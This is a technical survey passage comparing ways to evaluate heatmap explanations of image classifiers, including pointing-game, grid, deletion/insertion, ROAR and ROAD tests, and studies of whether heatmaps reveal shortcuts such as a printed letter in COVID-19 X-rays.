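Zhang and colleagues also tested the heatmaps on phrases from photo captions. They used 1,000 photographs from Flickr30k Entities, in which people have linked each noun phrase to a box. Their network with 18,000 tags produced a heatmap for each word, and they averaged these over the phrase to rank candidate regions. The top-ranked region was correct for 28.5% of phrases with the MWP map and 26.2% with the c-MWP map. The contrast again helped with small objects, where MWP was correct for 15.0% and c-MWP for 21.2%.

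### I-GOS and low class scores

Qi and colleagues reject the pointing game as a measure of faithfulness but report results for it in a supplement. They ran I-GOS and plain mask search on VGG16, using 2,000 random photographs each from COCO and VOC 2007, and took the figures for the other methods from an earlier paper. RISE, which averages thousands of random masks, had the highest accuracy, with 50.7% on COCO and 87.3% on VOC. I-GOS came second on both, ahead of the c-MWP map (49.6% and 80.0%) and well ahead of plain mask search. The top three methods were within about one percentage point of each other on COCO, too small a gap to rank them on a sample of this size.

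Qi and colleagues think the weakness described earlier affected both mask searches here, because VGG16 gave some of the labelled objects very low scores. If the network gives a tie in the photograph a very low score, removing the tie can barely lower that score.

RISE did not seem to have this problem, probably because it depends only on relative differences between masks. If the class probability is 0.002 when the tie is visible and 0.001 when it is hidden, the masks that show the tie still get twice the weight. Excitation Backprop avoids the problem because it distributes a total of one however low the score is.

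Zhang and colleagues see it as an advantage that the pointing game excludes classification accuracy, because it then compares only how well the maps locate objects. With a mask search, however, a miss may mean that the network did not recognise the object, in which case there was little to explain.

### When the evidence lies outside the object

The main objection to all these tests is that classifiers sometimes recognise an object by its surroundings. When one does, a faithful heatmap misses the object, and the tests count this as an error. Qi and colleagues call it a common pitfall to judge a heatmap by human understanding of the image, and give the pointing game as their example.

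Zhang and colleagues show two failures that may be of this kind. The map for "sink" mentioned earlier fell on the tap, and a map for "skis" fell on the ski poles. COCO has no class for taps or ski poles, so nothing in the retraining discouraged the network from using a tap as evidence for a sink. To find out whether it did, one would have to cover the tap and see whether the score for "sink" falls.

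These are real failures for Zhang and colleagues, because their stated aim was to locate objects as well as explain classifications, using networks trained without bounding boxes. The pointing game directly measures how well a heatmap locates objects. The problem arises when people treat the same score as a measure of faithfulness.

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues trained a network to recognise three types of brain tumour in MRI scans, with 97.9% accuracy. Their heatmaps peaked inside the tumour in 75.1% of meningiomas but only 23.6% of gliomas, although the two types cover a similar share of the image and the network recognises them about equally well. Meningiomas have sharp borders, while gliomas grow into the surrounding tissue and make it swell. The researchers suggest that the network may use this swelling, which lies outside the tumour's outline, but they did not test this.

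A map can also hit the object without being faithful to the network. Always choosing the centre of the image scores 69.5% on VOC without using any network. In the same MRI study, LayerCAM, another relative of Grad-CAM, had the best pointing-game score of the eight older methods, 30.7%. But when Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues replaced the weights of the network's final classification layer with random numbers, LayerCAM's maps still had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the original ones. They conclude that its pointing-game score is weak evidence of explanatory quality.

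### Grids in which only one cell counts

One way to meet the objection is to build images for which the experimenter knows where the evidence can be. An early version, the grid pointing game, arranges four photographs of different classes in a two-by-two grid. The network must have classified each of them with at least 99% confidence. For the class of cell $i$, the score is the share of the positive heatmap values $A^+$ that fall inside that cell:

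$$L_i=\frac{\sum_{p\in \text{cell } i}A^+(p)}{\sum_{\text{all } p}A^+(p)}.$$

A perfect map scores 1 and a uniform map scores 0.25. The whole cell counts as correct, so a map loses no points for highlighting the background of the right photograph.

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) point out in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* that the grid does not fully remove the problem, because the network still combines evidence from all four cells. If two cells show different breeds of dog, the fur in one can raise the score for the other breed, and a map that marks both cells is then faithful.

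Rao and colleagues' solution, DiFull, changes the network so that each photograph in the grid passes through the convolutional layers separately and gets its own copy of the final classification layers. The other three cells cannot influence that copy's score, so any importance a heatmap gives them is wrong. They also put two photographs of the same class in opposite corners, to catch methods that highlight everything typical of the class whether or not the network used it.

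Grad-CAM fails this test at its usual layer. For example, a feature map might have four cells with activations $(4,0,0,4)$, where the first and last cells each contain a dog. If only the first cell is connected to the score, the gradient might be $(0.5,0,0,0)$. Grad-CAM averages the gradient to 0.125 and multiplies the whole feature map by it, which gives $(0.5,0,0,0.5)$, so half of the importance lands on a dog that had no influence on the score. Multiplying each activation by its own gradient gives $(2,0,0,0)$, which correctly places all the importance on the first dog.

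On VGG11 and ResNet18, the gradient methods, including integrated gradients, were nearly perfect on DiFull, because the gradient for a disconnected cell is zero. RISE gave noisy results, since a random mask that reveals part of the right cell usually reveals parts of others too. On the ordinary grid, the gradient methods did poorly at the pixels, where positive values were almost as likely to fall outside the right cell as inside it. But when Rao and colleagues applied integrated gradients to the last convolutional layer, it did about as well as Grad-CAM. Apparent differences between methods can therefore come from the layers used. This matters for the 2016 results because Zhang and colleagues took their own maps from middle layers but the gradient from the pixels. However, when they took the gradient at middle layers of GoogleNet, its accuracy changed little except at the last block.

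*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023), a follow-up by the same team, is more relevant to Excitation Backprop. It adds a form of LRP that uses the $z^+$ rule in nearly all convolutional layers and a rule that includes both positive and negative contributions in the fully connected ones. On the ordinary grid, this was the only backward method that did well at every depth of VGG19 and ResNet152, including the input pixels.

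The team attributes this success to the $z^+$ rule passing on only positive shares, so that a value that is positive when it enters the convolutional layers stays positive down to the pixels. The signs at the pixels therefore largely copy those at the last convolutional layer, where most methods localise well. When the team gave negative contributions almost equal weight in the convolutional layers, localisation at the pixels became poor. A good score therefore does not show that the map reflects what those layers compute. The same caution should apply to the c-MWP map, which similarly has signed values at the top and uses only positive weights below, although neither study tested Excitation Backprop.

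DiFull cannot guarantee that the $z^+$ rule is faithful either. The rule can give different maps for two networks that compute the same function, as the earlier example with duplicated units showed for Excitation Backprop. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* shows that this makes it possible to build an equivalent network in which pixels with no influence get high values.

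Neither study included I-GOS. It would probably pass DiFull because masking a disconnected cell doesn't change the classifier's score, so the area penalty would keep that cell unmasked, except perhaps near the border. DiFull tests only whether importance stays inside the right cell, so a map that marks the wrong part of that cell still gets full credit. For this reason, the 2023 study describes a good DiFull score as necessary but not sufficient.

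### Where localisation and removal disagree

Removal tests, such as the deletion score, don't depend on where people think the object is. Three studies from 2026 applied both kinds of test to the same heatmaps, and the best method often differed between the two.

Zhang and Günther (2026), in *FAME*, compared five methods on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. FAME changes the image in small steps to lower the class score and uses the size of the change at each pixel, after smoothing, as the heatmap. FullGradCAM, which combines gradients from all layers, overlapped best with the object boxes, with an IoU of 48.8% against 46.1% for FAME at the lowest threshold. But removing the top tenth of the pixels had a much larger effect with FAME's ranking than with FullGradCAM's, 0.43 against 0.25 on a scale where higher is better. FAME still led with 30% of the pixels removed, but FullGradCAM was ahead at 50%.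 Zhang and Günther say that not all parts of an object matter for its classification, so a map that covers the whole object may rank unimportant pixels highly.

*Playing the Network Backward* found a similar split between localisation and removal tests on a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. The paper's own method placed 71% of its positive values inside the object's outline, compared with 64% for the best existing method. In a removal test where lower is better, it scored 7.48, compared with 6.43 for AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers. Choosing the new method's settings for faithfulness instead of localisation improved its score to 6.78, still worse than AttnLRP's. The paper warns that concentrating the signal on the strongest paths can discard evidence outside the outline that the network uses. On VGG16 and ResNet50, too, the new method was best at matching outlines and LRP was best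 at removal.

KernelSHAP won the pointing game in that study with 96%, but the scoring method helped it. KernelSHAP divides the image into patches, 80 in this study, and gives every pixel in a patch the same value, so its highest "point" is a whole patch. The scoring software counted a hit if any pixel of that patch lay on the object. When the researchers instead drew one pixel at random from the patch, KernelSHAP scored lower than one of their own methods.

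In the MRI study by Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues, adding the finer layer improved the pointing-game score from 25.8% to 43.3% but worsened the deletion score from 0.453 to 0.510. The pointing-game score rose mainly because a small tumour may fit inside one cell of the coarse layer's 8 by 8 grid. They attribute the worse deletion score to the test itself, arguing that replacing brain tissue produces images unlike any in the training data, and that scattered removals disrupt the image less coherently than removing one solid region. On VOC photographs, where they consider deletion more reliable, adding the finer layer slightly improved the deletion score, from 0.353 to 0.349.

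## Tests that delete or reveal the highlighted pixels

Removal tests replace the pixels that a heatmap ranks highest and measure how the class probability changes, so they don't penalize a map for marking evidence outside the object. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced the deletion and insertion scores, which many later studies adopted.

### Two curves from one ranking

The deletion and insertion scores used in the tests of I-GOS are both areas under a curve. Each test removes or reveals pixels in steps, starting with those the heatmap ranks highest, runs the network after each step and plots the class probability against the fraction of pixels changed. A good heatmap gives a small area for deletion and a large one for insertion.

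The toy network gives an example of both curves for class A, with zero as the replacement value. Ranking the inputs by the plain MWP map gives the order $x_1,x_2,x_3$, and ranking them by gradient size gives $x_3,x_1,x_2$.

| Ranking | Test | Start | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1,x_2,x_3$ | Deletion | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| $x_1,x_2,x_3$ | Insertion | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
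| $x_3,x_1,x_2$ | Deletion | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| $x_3,x_1,x_2$ | Insertion | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.40 |

In the first row, the average heights of the three segments are 0.44, 0.01 and 0.26, and their mean is 0.24. The empty input gives 0.50 only because the toy network has two classes. With 1,000 classes the value would normally be close to zero. The first insertion curve dips at the end because $x_3$ counts against A. Qi and colleagues saw similar dips with photographs and attributed them to features of other classes.

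Both tests use only the order of the pixels, so the scores depend on how signs are treated. The gradient for A is $(3,2,-5)$. Ranking the inputs by signed value gives the order $x_1,x_2,x_3$ and the good scores, while ranking them by absolute value puts $x_3$ first. Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, measured this effect with ResNet50 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, scoring each method by its insertion result minus its deletion result. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, scored 0.165 when they ranked pixels by absolute value and 0.020 when they counted only positive values. Integrated gradients scored 0.080 and 0.076 respectively, so which method scores better depends on this choice.

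Ties between pixels can also change the scores. The contrastive map for A is $(\frac23,0,0)$ after its negative value is set to zero, so $x_2$ and $x_3$ tie. If the software places $x_3$ before $x_2$, the deletion score worsens from 0.24 to 0.52 and the insertion score from 0.90 to 0.73. Any map with large areas of exact zeros has this problem.

Petsiuk and colleagues filled removed pixels differently in the two tests. For insertion they started from a blurred photograph, because the network might classify an oval patch on a blank canvas as a balloon. For deletion they used a constant grey. Blurring a small region would hardly lower the class probability, because a good classifier can often infer the region's content from its surroundings.

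### RISE

RISE, the random-masking method that Petsiuk and colleagues proposed along with the scores, treats the network as a black box. It defines the importance of a pixel $u$ as the average class probability over the random masks that leave it visible:

$$R(u)=\mathbb E_M\big[P_c(M\odot x)\mid m_u=1\big].$$

The toy network has eight possible masks, four of which show $x_1$. The probabilities of A for those four are 0.50, 0.88, 1.00 and 1.00, so $x_1$ gets their average, 0.85. $x_2$ gets 0.69 and $x_3$ gets 0.35. Although $x_3$ counts against A, its value is still positive, but it is below the average of 0.60 over all eight masks. The values in a RISE map are therefore meaningful only relative to one another.

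A photograph has too many possible masks to try them all, and masks that switch single pixels on and off could act like adversarial examples. RISE therefore randomly turns each cell of a 7 by 7 grid on or off with equal probability, enlarges the grid smoothly to the size of the image and shifts it by a random amount. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50. They report that the maps are sometimes noisy, especially when the objects differ in size.

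On ResNet50, RISE scored 0.108 on deletion and 0.727 on insertion, ahead of Grad-CAM with 0.123 and 0.677. On VGG16, RISE scored 0.098 and 0.666, so only its insertion score was better on ResNet50. Petsiuk and colleagues nonetheless say that the values are better for ResNet50 because it is the better classifier. A more confident network probably raises both curves, which improves the insertion score but worsens the deletion score, so heatmap scores are not comparable across networks.

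### The 2020 comparison with Excitation Backprop

Qi and colleagues tested I-GOS on 5,000 random photographs from ImageNet's validation set. For both tests they used a more strongly blurred copy of the photograph than Petsiuk and colleagues had used for insertion. The choice of fill has a large effect. RISE's insertion score on ResNet50 was 0.564 in their test, compared with 0.727 in 2018, and the different sample of photographs is unlikely to explain such a gap. The results for VGG19 were:

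| Method | Deletion, 224×224 | Insertion, 224×224 | Deletion, 28×28 | Insertion, 28×28 | Deletion, 14×14 | Insertion, 14×14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excitation Backprop | 0.204 | 0.473 | 0.220 | 0.526 | 0.233 | 0.545 |
| Plain mask search | 0.048 | 0.416 | 0.106 | 0.534 | 0.175 | 0.565 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.066 | 0.255 | – | – | – | – |
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.514 | – | – | – | – |
| Grad-CAM | – | – | – | – | 0.153 | 0.594 |
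| I-GOS | 0.034 | 0.525 | 0.090 | 0.570 | 0.121 | 0.639 |

I-GOS had the best score in every column and at every resolution on ResNet50. At 7 by 7 on ResNet50, however, Grad-CAM came close in a fraction of the time, scoring 0.168 on deletion and 0.652 on insertion, compared with 0.161 and 0.663 for I-GOS.

Excitation Backprop had the worst deletion score at every resolution. At 224 by 224, however, it scored well above plain mask search and integrated gradients on insertion. Its top-ranked pixels therefore contained evidence the network could use, but removing them left enough evidence elsewhere to keep the probability up. A broad, smooth map would produce this pattern. Qi and colleagues instead attribute this to irrelevant highlights and cite the proof about guided backpropagation, but that proof does not cover Excitation Backprop.

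They call the method only "Excitation BP" and don't say whether they used the MWP or the c-MWP map, or at which layer they stopped the signal. The pattern fits the plain MWP map better, since that map spreads over whole objects, but a c-MWP map from a coarse layer might give similar numbers. The deletion score hardly changes between 14 by 14 and 224 by 224, which suggests that the 224 by 224 map was an enlarged coarse one. Excitation Backprop is also missing from the ResNet50 comparison, so its poor deletion result comes from only one network.

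### Why finer maps change both scores

The software ranks and replaces pixels at the heatmap's resolution. On a photograph 224 pixels wide, each cell of a 14 by 14 map is a block of 16 by 16 pixels. Revealing such a block shows the network a connected piece of the object with some context, which raises the insertion score. At full resolution, the first pixels revealed may be scattered dots, but such dots are effective for deletion because a few can break up a feature. Between the coarsest and finest maps in the table, I-GOS's deletion score improves from 0.121 to 0.034, while its insertion score worsens from 0.639 to 0.525. Comparisons between methods are therefore fair only within a column.

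*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) describes the same trade-off for a different black-box method on MobileNetV2, a small convolutional network. Sharper maps did better on deletion and coarser ones on insertion, and the paper uses this to explain RISE's high insertion scores. It recommends deletion as the better test because its first images are close to the original photograph, whereas insertion starts far from any real image. Qi and colleagues favor using both tests, since an adversarial mask can get an excellent deletion score and a blurry mask can get a good insertion score.

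### Optimising what the test measures

I-GOS searches for pixels that lower the class score when blurred, and the deletion test then applies the same blur to those pixels in the same network. The search uses the class score and a single mask, with penalties for area and roughness, while the test uses the class probability at every cut-off in the pixel ranking. The two are still similar enough that a good deletion score for I-GOS mainly shows that its search succeeded. It is weak evidence against Excitation Backprop, which does not optimise anything for the individual image.

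Qi and colleagues reply that insertion is an independent check. I-GOS does not optimise insertion, and a mask that merely disrupts the image should score poorly on it. I-GOS had the highest insertion scores, which is good evidence that its masks usually contain real evidence for the class. But the check is not fully independent, because it uses the same blur and network that I-GOS uses to optimise its masks.

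The size of I-GOS's advantage over plain mask search also depends on the penalties. In the main comparison, Qi and colleagues chose the settings that worked best for each method, and I-GOS scored 0.570 on insertion at 28 by 28, against 0.534 for plain mask search. With the weak penalties that suited plain mask search, the lead shrank to 0.542 against 0.534. The lead was larger with stronger penalties, and I-GOS also had the better deletion score at all three settings.

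The reply does not work for iGOS++, which also optimises insertion. An experiment in the *iGOS++* paper shows how easily a search can raise the score it optimises. On ResNet50 at 28 by 28, a search with only an insertion term scored 0.723 on insertion, close to full iGOS++ at 0.728, but its deletion score was much worse, at 0.132 against 0.093. An adversarial mask is less likely to do well on both tests than on one, but neither score is independent of the search when it optimises both.

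The paper includes a check that uses neither score. It compares iGOS++ maps for a small network trained on pictures of clothes, once with the correct labels and once with random ones. The maps for the two versions differed clearly. Scrambling a trained network's weights is a less informative test, because the search then has nothing to lower and returns its starting mask.

Another way to reduce circularity is to test the masks on a network that took no part in the search. Trędowicz and colleagues did this for SEAMS in both directions. As described earlier, masks transferred from a transformer to a convolutional network kept part of their advantage over random pixels. In reverse, with a tenth of the pixels visible, ViT-S/16's average class probability was 60% with ConvNeXt-Tiny's masks, compared with 59% with its own masks and 52% with scattered random pixels. The masks thus contain evidence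 that is useful to more than one network, but this test does not measure whether either network relies on that evidence in the full photograph.

### Images unlike the training data

Greying out a tenth of a photograph's pixels makes it unlike anything in the training data, so a fall in the class probability may come from the lost evidence or from the image's unfamiliarity. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured the effect of unfamiliarity alone in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant, ResNet50's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A new ResNet50 trained on photographs with the same kind of damage reached 63.5%. Most of the information needed to classify the photographs had therefore survived, but the original network could not use it.

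Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). It computes a heatmap for every training and test image, replaces the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour and trains a new network from scratch on the altered images. If the heatmaps are good, the new network's accuracy should drop sharply. They tested 18 methods on three photograph collections, replacing several different fractions of the pixels and training five networks in each case.

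Deleting inputs without retraining the model can make a useless ranking look informative. In one artificial dataset, only four of the 16 inputs carried information about the label, and the ranking put those four last, the worst possible order. Without retraining, a linear model's accuracy soon fell as inputs were deleted in that order, but with retraining it stayed level until all 12 uninformative inputs were gone.

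On the photographs, gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking. The only methods that clearly beat the random ranking took gradients from several noisy copies of the image and averaged their squares or computed their variance. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages the signed gradients, did worse than a single gradient map.

Neither Excitation Backprop nor I-GOS was among the 18 methods, but Extremal Perturbations, a related mask search, has been tested with ROAR. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), it and Grad-CAM did best on a dataset of small photographs. With integrated gradients, accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels had been removed. The paper suggests that smoothness helped the two best methods, because smoothing the maps from its own method brought them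 up to the same level.

Retraining also changes what the test measures, because the new network can learn to use evidence that the original one ignored. Suppose a network recognises buses only by their wheels. A faithful heatmap marks the wheels, but after they are removed, a new network can learn to use the windows. Its accuracy would hardly fall, so the heatmap would score poorly on ROAR. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundancy can delay the drop in accuracy, and they test many removal levels so that a sudden fall can reveal the redundancy.

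### Better filling-in

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found that the shape of the removed region can reveal the class. Suppose the task is to classify whether an object is on the left or the right. A good heatmap marks the object, so removing the marked pixels leaves a grey hole on the same side. The retrained network can infer the class from the hole's position, so its accuracy stays high and the good heatmap gets a bad score.

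They separate the two sources of information. If $C$ is the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the image after filling in, the information about the class that a new network can use is

$$I(x';C)=I(C;x'\mid M)+I(C;M)-I(C;M\mid x').$$

The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which the test is supposed to measure. The second is the information about the class in the mask's shape. The third offsets the second, but it is zero if the mask can be reconstructed from the filled-in image, for example when every removed pixel is filled with a colour reserved for that purpose.

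Rong and colleagues' remedy, ROAD (RemOve And Debias), makes the removed area harder to detect. It estimates each removed pixel from its neighbours and adds a little noise. For example, in a row of pixels with the values 10, ?, ?, 40, requiring each missing pixel to equal the average of its two neighbours gives 20 and 30. The filled-in image is also less unlike the images the original network was trained on, so ROAD needs no retraining, which reduces computation by up to 99%. In their experiments, the ranking of methods also depended less on whether the most or the least relevant pixels were removed first.

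ROAR and ROAD also favour blurry maps, according to Song, Cha and Seo (2023) in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*. They ran ROAR on photographs of 200 bird species with two rankings that ignore the classifier. One removed random single pixels and the other removed a random rectangle. With half the image gone, the newly trained network's accuracy was 71% with single pixels removed and 28% with a rectangle removed. Removing a solid region destroys more information than removing scattered pixels, so a blurry map, which removes solid regions, starts with an advantage.

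Song and colleagues then blurred existing heatmaps without using the image or the network, so the blurring couldn't add information about what the network does. It still lowered accuracy, which counts as an improvement, in 76 of 81 comparisons under ROAR and 78 of 81 under ROAD. The exception was Grad-CAM, where results were inconclusive, probably because its maps are already coarse.

They also constructed an extreme case in which an image has two pixels, each randomly 0 or 1, and the label equals the first pixel. One network's heatmap marks the first pixel and another's marks the second. If we replace both maps with one that always marks the first pixel, the map no longer depends on the network it explains, but ROAR gives a perfect result for both networks because removing that pixel makes the label unpredictable.

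Mask searches use a coarse grid and a roughness penalty, which both produce smooth maps, so part of a good ROAR or ROAD score may come from the smoothness these constraints impose. The same would apply to Excitation Backprop's maps from middle layers.

### SEAMS and iGOS++ on vision transformers

In July 2026, Trędowicz and colleagues compared ten methods on two vision transformers, ViT-B/16 and DeiT-III-B/16, in the most recent benchmark to include a member of the I-GOS family. Their main deletion test reverses the usual order, removing the least relevant pixels first, up to 90% of the image. A good ranking keeps the probability high, so higher scores are better. Their own method, SEAMS, came first with 68.1 and 71.6 on the two models. iGOS++ scored 59.3 and 65.3, and integrated gradients scored 54.0 and 44.7.

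This test fills the gaps with a constant colour. Trędowicz and colleagues therefore ran three more with ROAD's filling-in. The results on ViT-B/16, as average class probabilities in per cent, were:

| Method | Constant fill, least relevant first (higher is better) | ROAD, top 10% kept (higher) | ROAD, least relevant first (higher) | ROAD, most relevant first (lower) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAMS | 68.1 | 74.2 | 80.2 | 39.7 |
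| DAVE | 61.9 | 56.4 | 76.7 | 64.7 |
| iGOS++ | 59.3 | 42.8 | 76.2 | 27.4 |
| Extremal Perturbations | 55.7 | 23.7 | 70.4 | 44.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 54.0 | 51.0 | 83.1 | 51.2 |

Integrated gradients overtook iGOS++ when only the top 10% of the pixels were kept, including on DeiT-III-B/16, where they led by 49.6 to 45.1. They also had the best score of any method when ROAD removed the least relevant pixels first, but iGOS++ was far better when ROAD removed the most relevant first. The two removal orders therefore still rank the methods differently despite better filling-in, at least on these transformers.

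The shape of the maps probably explains much of the reversal. Integrated gradients mark scattered pixels. Interpolation restores much of the picture when only these pixels are kept, and fills the gaps when they are removed. The smoother masks of iGOS++ leave larger holes, which are harder to fill. In the transfer experiment, ViT-S/16 gave the class a probability of 52% when given a random tenth of the pixels, scattered evenly, and 14% when given a solid box of the same size in the centre. Integrated gradients reached only 28% in that experiment, less than the random pixels. The benchmark on the two larger transformers has no random ranking for comparison, so it is unclear whether 51.0 is a good result.

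Trędowicz and colleagues give the signs of the map's values as a further reason. The lowest-ranked pixels of a signed map are evidence against the class, so replacing them first can raise the class's probability above its original value. A deletion mask gives such pixels the same value as irrelevant ones, so it doesn't benefit from this increase.

SEAMS's lead warrants some caution because its inventors ran the comparison, and its objective, preserving the output with few pixels, is close to what three of the four tests measure. On a subset of 100 images, its score with 10% of the pixels kept rose from 73.1 to 79.6 when the search stopped after 50 steps instead of 500. A longer search gives a sparser mask, which leaves more pixels without a meaningful rank, so a test that keeps 10% of the pixels may keep many that the mask had discarded. The benchmark includes neither Excitation Backprop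 nor the original I-GOS, so it cannot update the 2020 comparison between the two.

### When the protocol decides the ranking

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, September 2026) compared four kinds of removal while keeping the network and the heatmaps the same. The network was a transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into "no lesion", "benign" and "malignant". The four kinds, applied to 116 test scans, were very dark values, very bright values, the darkest value in each scan, and attention masking, which stops the transformer from using the chosen patches.

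When deleted patches were filled with very dark values, all methods had deletion scores between 0.346 and 0.358, and a random ranking scored 0.355. Grad-CAM beat the random ranking by 0.008. With attention masking, Grad-CAM scored 0.336 and the random ranking 0.512. The maps had not changed, so the dark patches must have disturbed the network so much that their position hardly mattered. Poolpol and colleagues consider attention masking the soundest of the four ways to delete patches, because it removes a patch without replacing it.

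The top-scoring method also changed. Gradient Attention Rollout, which combines attention and gradients across layers, did slightly better than Grad-CAM with dark replacement values and worse with bright ones. With attention masking, the two tied on deletion over the whole curve, Gradient Attention Rollout was better on deletion over the first 30% of removals, and Grad-CAM was better on insertion. The confidence intervals overlap in all these cases, so the order of the top two is uncertain.

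They also averaged each method's maps over the three classes, which removes the class-specific part. Grad-CAM's deletion score then worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, not far from random, so most of its advantage had come from showing what distinguished one diagnosis from the others. For another method, GMAR, averaging made almost no difference (0.445 against 0.444), which suggests that its maps hardly depended on the class. Running a removal test on both the original and the averaged maps can therefore reveal a lack of class-specificity. The study covers one task and a classifier that was right in only 57% of the test cases, and it did not include Excitation Backprop or any mask search.

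## Finding faults in real classifiers and informing people

A heatmap can do well on removal tests and still be of little use to the people looking at it. Many developers hope heatmaps will reveal shortcuts, which are features that accompany the right answer in the training data but have nothing to do with the task. *iGOS++* describes a case where they did.

### The letter that triggered a COVID-19 diagnosis

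In 2020, Khorram and colleagues trained a classifier called COVID-Net on COVIDx, a public collection of chest X-rays labelled "normal", "pneumonia" or "COVID-19". COVIDx has 13,786 training images and 1,572 validation images. They then made iGOS++ maps of 32 by 32 values. To their surprise, some maps highlighted a single printed letter "R" instead of the lungs. Radiographers usually add such letters to mark the patient's right or left side.

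The usual removal tests were consistent with the maps. For one patient, the classifier gave COVID-19 a probability of 43%, the highest of the three classes, when only the top-ranked 6% of pixels were revealed on a blurred background. In other examples, blurring a small share of the top-ranked pixels, such as 12%, changed the classifier's diagnosis.

Khorram and colleagues also ran a check that didn't depend on the heatmaps. They blurred a few X-rays of patients with COVID-19 or pneumonia so heavily that the classifier labelled them all normal. They then used text-detection software to find the letters in each image and restored only the small boxes containing them. The classifier now labelled every image COVID-19, including those of patients with pneumonia. The letters can therefore trigger the diagnosis when the lungs are too blurred to provide evidence. It is less clear how much the letters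 affect the diagnosis when the lungs are sharp. Erasing only the letters from the original X-rays and running the same classifier again could test this.

The team instead removed the characters from all the training and validation images, filled the gaps using the surrounding pixels, and retrained the classifier.

| Images | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With characters | 95.19% | 95.75% | 91.85% | 93.81% |
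| Characters removed | 95.93% | 95.70% | 94.49% | 95.08% |

Recall is the share of COVID-19 cases that the classifier finds, precision is the share of its COVID-19 diagnoses that are correct, and the F1 score combines the two. The new classifier missed about a third fewer cases. Its precision stayed the same, although the paper's abstract says that both recall and precision improved.

This result is a little surprising, because if the letters caused false diagnoses of COVID-19, removing them should mainly have raised precision. Perhaps the first classifier relied on the letters so much that it missed patients whose X-rays had none. Chance may also have contributed, since the team reports only the best validation result for each classifier. The validation images come from the same collection as the training images, so the gain doesn't show that the classifier would do better at a new hospital.

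Grad-CAM's map for the same network had only 8 by 8 cells, each covering 16 times the area of an iGOS++ cell. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* reports that the map highlighted the chest in general, with no specific location. The team attributes this to the low resolution, which makes it hard to single out one letter. But resolution may not be the whole reason, because even a coarse map can highlight a corner. In a textbook experiment, Birchfield trained a network to associate a white square in the corner of an image with the class "automobile". Grad-CAM's highest point landed on the square in 100% of the marked images, and the plain gradient's in 96%. In the X-ray case, the network may have used both the lungs and the letter, and Grad-CAM may have given more weight to the lungs.

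The X-ray case shows that a fine-grained heatmap can lead developers to a fault they did not suspect. It doesn't show how often this happens or how many faults the same maps would miss. The paper compares iGOS++ only with Grad-CAM here, so other methods might also have found the letter.

### Planted shortcuts

Researchers can measure how reliably heatmaps reveal shortcuts by building a shortcut into the training data. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues did this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) for three tasks: estimating bone age from hand X-rays, grading arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognising dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of only one class. In the bone-age task, every training image with the tag was labelled "pre-puberty".

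They then checked that the network had learned the shortcut by adding the tag to images of other classes and counting how often the prediction changed to the tagged class. They classified a network as relying on the shortcut if this happened more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it happened less than 10% of the time for every class and shortcut.

They tested the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, but not Excitation Backprop or any mask search. They compared heatmaps using SSIM, the measure of visual similarity that the scrambling tests also used. The ideal map for a network that relies on the tag marks only the tag. These are the results for the bone-age task:

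| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut network on tagged images, and the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network on tagged images, and the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Shortcut and normal networks on tagged images | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Shortcut and normal networks on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

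The maps highlight the tag when the network relies on it (first row), but they also tend to highlight it when the network doesn't use it (second row), so a user who sees the tag highlighted can't conclude that the network depends on it. On the dog photographs, for example, the normal network's plain gradient map was closer to the ideal map (0.76) than the shortcut network's was (0.71). None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even to someone looking for it.

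The last row covers a user who doesn't suspect the tag and inspects only images without it. Guided backpropagation gives similar maps for both networks, so nothing would alert the user. The other three methods score below 0.4, which Adebayo and colleagues class as weak similarity, so their maps differ between the networks. But the user normally has only one network, and a map of an untagged image can't highlight a tag that isn't there. The differences may also be partly noise. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), a response from the same year, disputes the general conclusion. It proposes another way to compare explanation methods and argues that some may detect unsuspected shortcuts.

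Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some participants received a warning about possible shortcuts. For the classifier with a shortcut, the median rating was 4 without any explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad heatmaps, whether or not participants had received the warning. The heatmaps made people more doubtful but did not lead them to reject the classifier. The only group that rejected it, with a median of 2, had received the warning and saw results from TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a class depends on a concept the user names, such as "stripes".

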